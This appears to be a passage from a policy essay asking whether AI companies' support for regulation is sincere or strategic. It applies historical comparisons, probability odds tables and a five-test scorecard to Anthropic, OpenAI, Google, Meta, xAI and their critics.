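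Timing can be a misleading sign of sincerity. An early proposal may be meant to head off a stronger one. In 1960, for example, business groups and the American Medical Association backed a modest programme of medical aid for poor older people because they hoped it would reduce the demand for Medicare. Anthropic's early support for a federal disclosure law could have had the same purpose, although its later call for a power to block releases makes that less likely. A late change of position may be sincere if the company has learned something.

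One way to tell is to look at what else had changed by the time a company changed its position. Congress changed between January 1964 and May 1965, while older people's medical bills stayed much the same. Altman's reversal on licences looks similar. By May 2025 the powerful models he had wanted to license were closer, which should have strengthened his case, but the politics had turned against licensing. The rapid progress of Chinese developers may also have changed his mind.

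Comparing companies' public statements with their private lobbying has exposed contradictions in other industries. According to *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024), ExxonMobil, Glencore and Stellantis publicly promised to become greener while quietly lobbying against climate action. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large American companies, publicly supported the fight against climate change but lobbied against stricter rules.

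Outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for AI companies. Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the spring of 2026, but the public filings don't show what they asked for. OpenAI accepts in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that AI developers have a responsibility to be clear about their positions and how they advocate for them. It and its competitors could meet that responsibility by publishing every letter and proposed amendment they send to legislators.

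A company's silence is also hard to interpret. Hacker and Pierson argue that before the 1930s, American states often held back from social legislation because they feared businesses would leave, whether or not anyone lobbied. A large AI company may similarly get a weaker law without asking for one.

The fourth test usually takes time, because a company's interests may not change for years. Xcel fails it, since its view of renewable energy changed as soon as it saw who would pay. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually abandoned that position and sought defence partnerships. They may have had good reasons, but changing position when a new market opened suggests that their commitment was not very firm.

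### Putting odds on sincerity

The fifth test matters most, and the other four help answer it. If a self-interested company would have done the same thing, the act is no evidence of motive, even if it is welcome. Simple arithmetic, using invented probabilities, shows how much an act should count.

Suppose an observer first thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, so the odds that it is sincere are 1:1. The company then endorses a disclosure law that it already complies with. A sincere company would do this with a probability of 0.9 and a strategic one with a probability of 0.8, because the endorsement takes little effort and looks good. Multiplying the starting odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, raises the odds of sincerity to only 1.125:1.

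Next, the company backs compulsory audits that its own trade group opposes. Suppose a sincere company would do this with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.3. The odds that the company is sincere then double to 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 2.25 divided by 3.25, or 69 per cent.

| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Odds afterwards | Chance that it is sincere |
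|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 1:1 | 50% |
| Endorses a disclosure law that it already meets | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125:1 | 53% |
| Then backs audits against its trade group | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.25:1 | 69% |
| Or declines to back the audits | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.64:1 | 39% |

The endorsement would probably earn the company a lot of praise, but it raises the chance of sincerity by only three points. The last row is included because evidence has to be able to count for or against sincerity. A critic who would have treated a refusal to back audits as proof of bad faith has to give the company some credit for backing them.

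Observers can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose three states consider identical audit bills and the company backs them all. Doubling the odds of sincerity for each endorsement would bring them to 9:1, or 90 per cent. But once a company has backed the first bill, it will probably back the copies whatever its motive. If the probability of each further endorsement is 0.95 for a sincere company and 0.9 for a strategic one, backing both copies raises the probability of sincerity only from 69 to about 71 per cent. The same caution applies to the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois.

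Two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the company if they start from different odds. Some people think that frontier models cost so much to train that only a company devoted to profit can raise the money, so they might start at 1:9. After the same endorsement and support for audits, they would reach 1:4, or a 20 per cent chance that the company is sincere.

### How the companies do

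Scorecards that rank AI companies don't establish whether a company's position is sincere, because they mostly measure other things. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists what companies have done about safety rules, such as Alibaba's help in drafting China's binding standard for labelling AI-generated content. But a company may help to write a rule because it wants the rule or because it wants to weaken it.

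The institute's newer index grades how companies handle safety. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Musk, xAI's chief executive, had backed SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests that a chief executive's support for regulation is a poor guide to how his company behaves.

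The institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. A company in a race might loosen its own promises and still sincerely want a law that bound everybody, so this finding doesn't prove that companies asking for regulation are hypocrites.

The companies' conduct on actual bills is more useful evidence. On SB 1047, Google registered as "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered only "concerns", although the letter Meta sent was more strongly worded. In August 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI were preparing to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The table applies the five tests to what these three and the other developers have done.

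| Company | Did its position cost it anything? | Did it move before passage looked likely? | Does its other conduct match? | Did its position survive a change in its interests? | Would a self-interested company have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: it turned down the Illinois liability shield | Sometimes: it endorsed SB 53 days before the Assembly's vote, but backed an earlier version of the Illinois audit law | Mostly, though it asked California to weaken enforcement in SB 1047 | Yes: it still wanted a power to block models after the government had restricted two of its own | Often, but probably not on the shield |
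| OpenAI | Sometimes: it accepted audits in Illinois | Usually not | Partly: its president helps to fund a campaign for lighter regulation | Doubtful: Altman dropped licences after the politics changed | Usually, though the audits are harder to explain |
| Google | Not much | No: it signed the EU's code after the AI Act had passed | Partly: it signed the code, but its trade groups fight state laws | No clear test yet | Yes |
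| Meta | Not much | No: it praised SB 53 only after the legislature had passed it | Yes: it opposes strict rules openly, and so do its trade groups | No clear test yet | Yes |
| xAI | Possibly: SB 1047 would probably have covered its largest models | Yes, on SB 1047 | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Possibly: SB 1047 would also have burdened OpenAI |

Anthropic does best on these tests, but it also has more to gain than its competitors from appearing to care about safety. It has built its reputation on safety, and cautious customers may choose it for that reason. Endorsing a mild safety law is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity from Anthropic than it would be from Meta. But Anthropic also supported the Illinois audits, which the Chamber of Progress opposed. The Chamber's members include Google and Amazon, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A company that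 wanted only to please its investors would probably have kept quiet.

OpenAI's record looks most like that of a consenter. It usually resisted strict proposals while it had a chance of stopping them, and supported milder ones when they were close to passing. Its support for the Illinois audits is a partial exception.

Meta's opposition may be sincere, since it objects to strict rules before they pass and its trade groups say much the same. But this position also suits its business, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta would think differently if it no longer gave models away. When Meta openly opposes a bill, it isn't pretending to want it, so the double-standard critique applies mainly where the company resists turning its own voluntary safety promises into law.

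### The accusers' interests

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture should face the same tests, because the accusation can be useful to them. A business that dislikes a bill can win support by calling it regulatory capture, a tactic some writers call "reverse regulatory capture". It works best on people who already distrust big companies, since they are the least likely to ask who gains if the bill fails.

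Many opponents of SB 1047 called it a scheme by the big AI companies to capture their regulators. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, they kept making the charge even after OpenAI, Google and Meta came out against the bill. Anyone who took the charge seriously should then have become less confident in it, though they could still have argued that Anthropic or xAI stood to gain.

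Investors in AI companies have an obvious interest in lighter regulation. Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* lists Andreessen Horowitz and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among those who provided the first $100 million for Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports it. When such investors warn that safety laws will crush start-ups, the warning helps the companies they own and has no downside for them. They would probably issue it whether or not they believed it, so it is weak evidence that they are sincere.

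A better test is whether opponents' complaints fade when a bill exempts small companies. New York's RAISE bill exempted small developers, and a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz still campaigned against it. Andreessen Horowitz also belongs to the Chamber of Progress, alongside Google, Apple and Amazon. If the largest technology companies wanted regulation to keep start-ups down, it would be odd for them to join the start-ups' investors in a trade group that opposes state AI laws.

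Nvidia profits when more companies train models, and it opposed Anthropic in the dispute over chip exports. Its objections to Anthropic's policies may be right, but a chip seller would probably raise them even if they were wrong.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, acts as self-interest would predict when he complains about standards written by larger competitors. But to the extent that he opposed a slowdown that would have helped Cohere catch up, he went against his company's interest, which is some evidence of sincerity. He may have expected the slowdown to apply to Cohere too, which would weaken that evidence.

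Safety campaigners also have a stake in the debate. They need donations and attention, which are easier to get if people think AI companies are dangerous and dishonest. Anthropic reportedly supplied much of Public First Action's money, so any praise the group gave Anthropic's policies would be weak evidence about the company.

An accuser who stands to gain from an accusation may still be right. Gomez's account of how American regulators protected three credit-rating agencies was largely accurate, and anyone can check it without knowing his interests. Accusations about motive are harder to check, so the accuser's interests matter more in judging them.

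### When belief and interest agree

The tests work only when a company's beliefs and interests conflict, and often they don't. People who worried about AI founded Anthropic, and some customers then chose it because it seemed careful. Its executives may believe in regulation and also profit from it, without knowing which reason matters more to them. The same could be true of Meta's executives and open models. In such cases outsiders can't establish the motive, but they can watch what the company does when acting on its belief would hurt its business.

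People within a large company also disagree with each other. In 2024 a researcher at a leading AI company told The Nation that colleagues who worked on safety seemed broadly in favour of SB 1047 and were annoyed by Anthropic's letter about it. Researchers, lobbyists, lawyers and investors may want different things, and the official position may reflect only whose view prevailed most recently. A company can therefore reverse its position even if no one in it has changed their mind or been insincere.

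The motive behind a proposal also doesn't determine whether the proposal is good. John Byrnes privately admitted that his health insurance plan had no chance of passing, and he didn't think it was justified as policy. He offered it so that Republicans would have an alternative to President Johnson's plan. Wilbur Mills, the Democrat who chaired the committee considering the president's bill, unexpectedly added Byrnes's plan to it. That plan is now Medicare Part B, which covers visits to the doctor. The American Medical Association, which had spent more than $900,000 advertising that the president's plan covered too little, was horrified by the expansion.

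Legislators could treat AI companies the same way. When a company opposes a state bill because it prefers a strong federal law, Congress can draft that law, with audits and penalties, and ask the company to endorse it.
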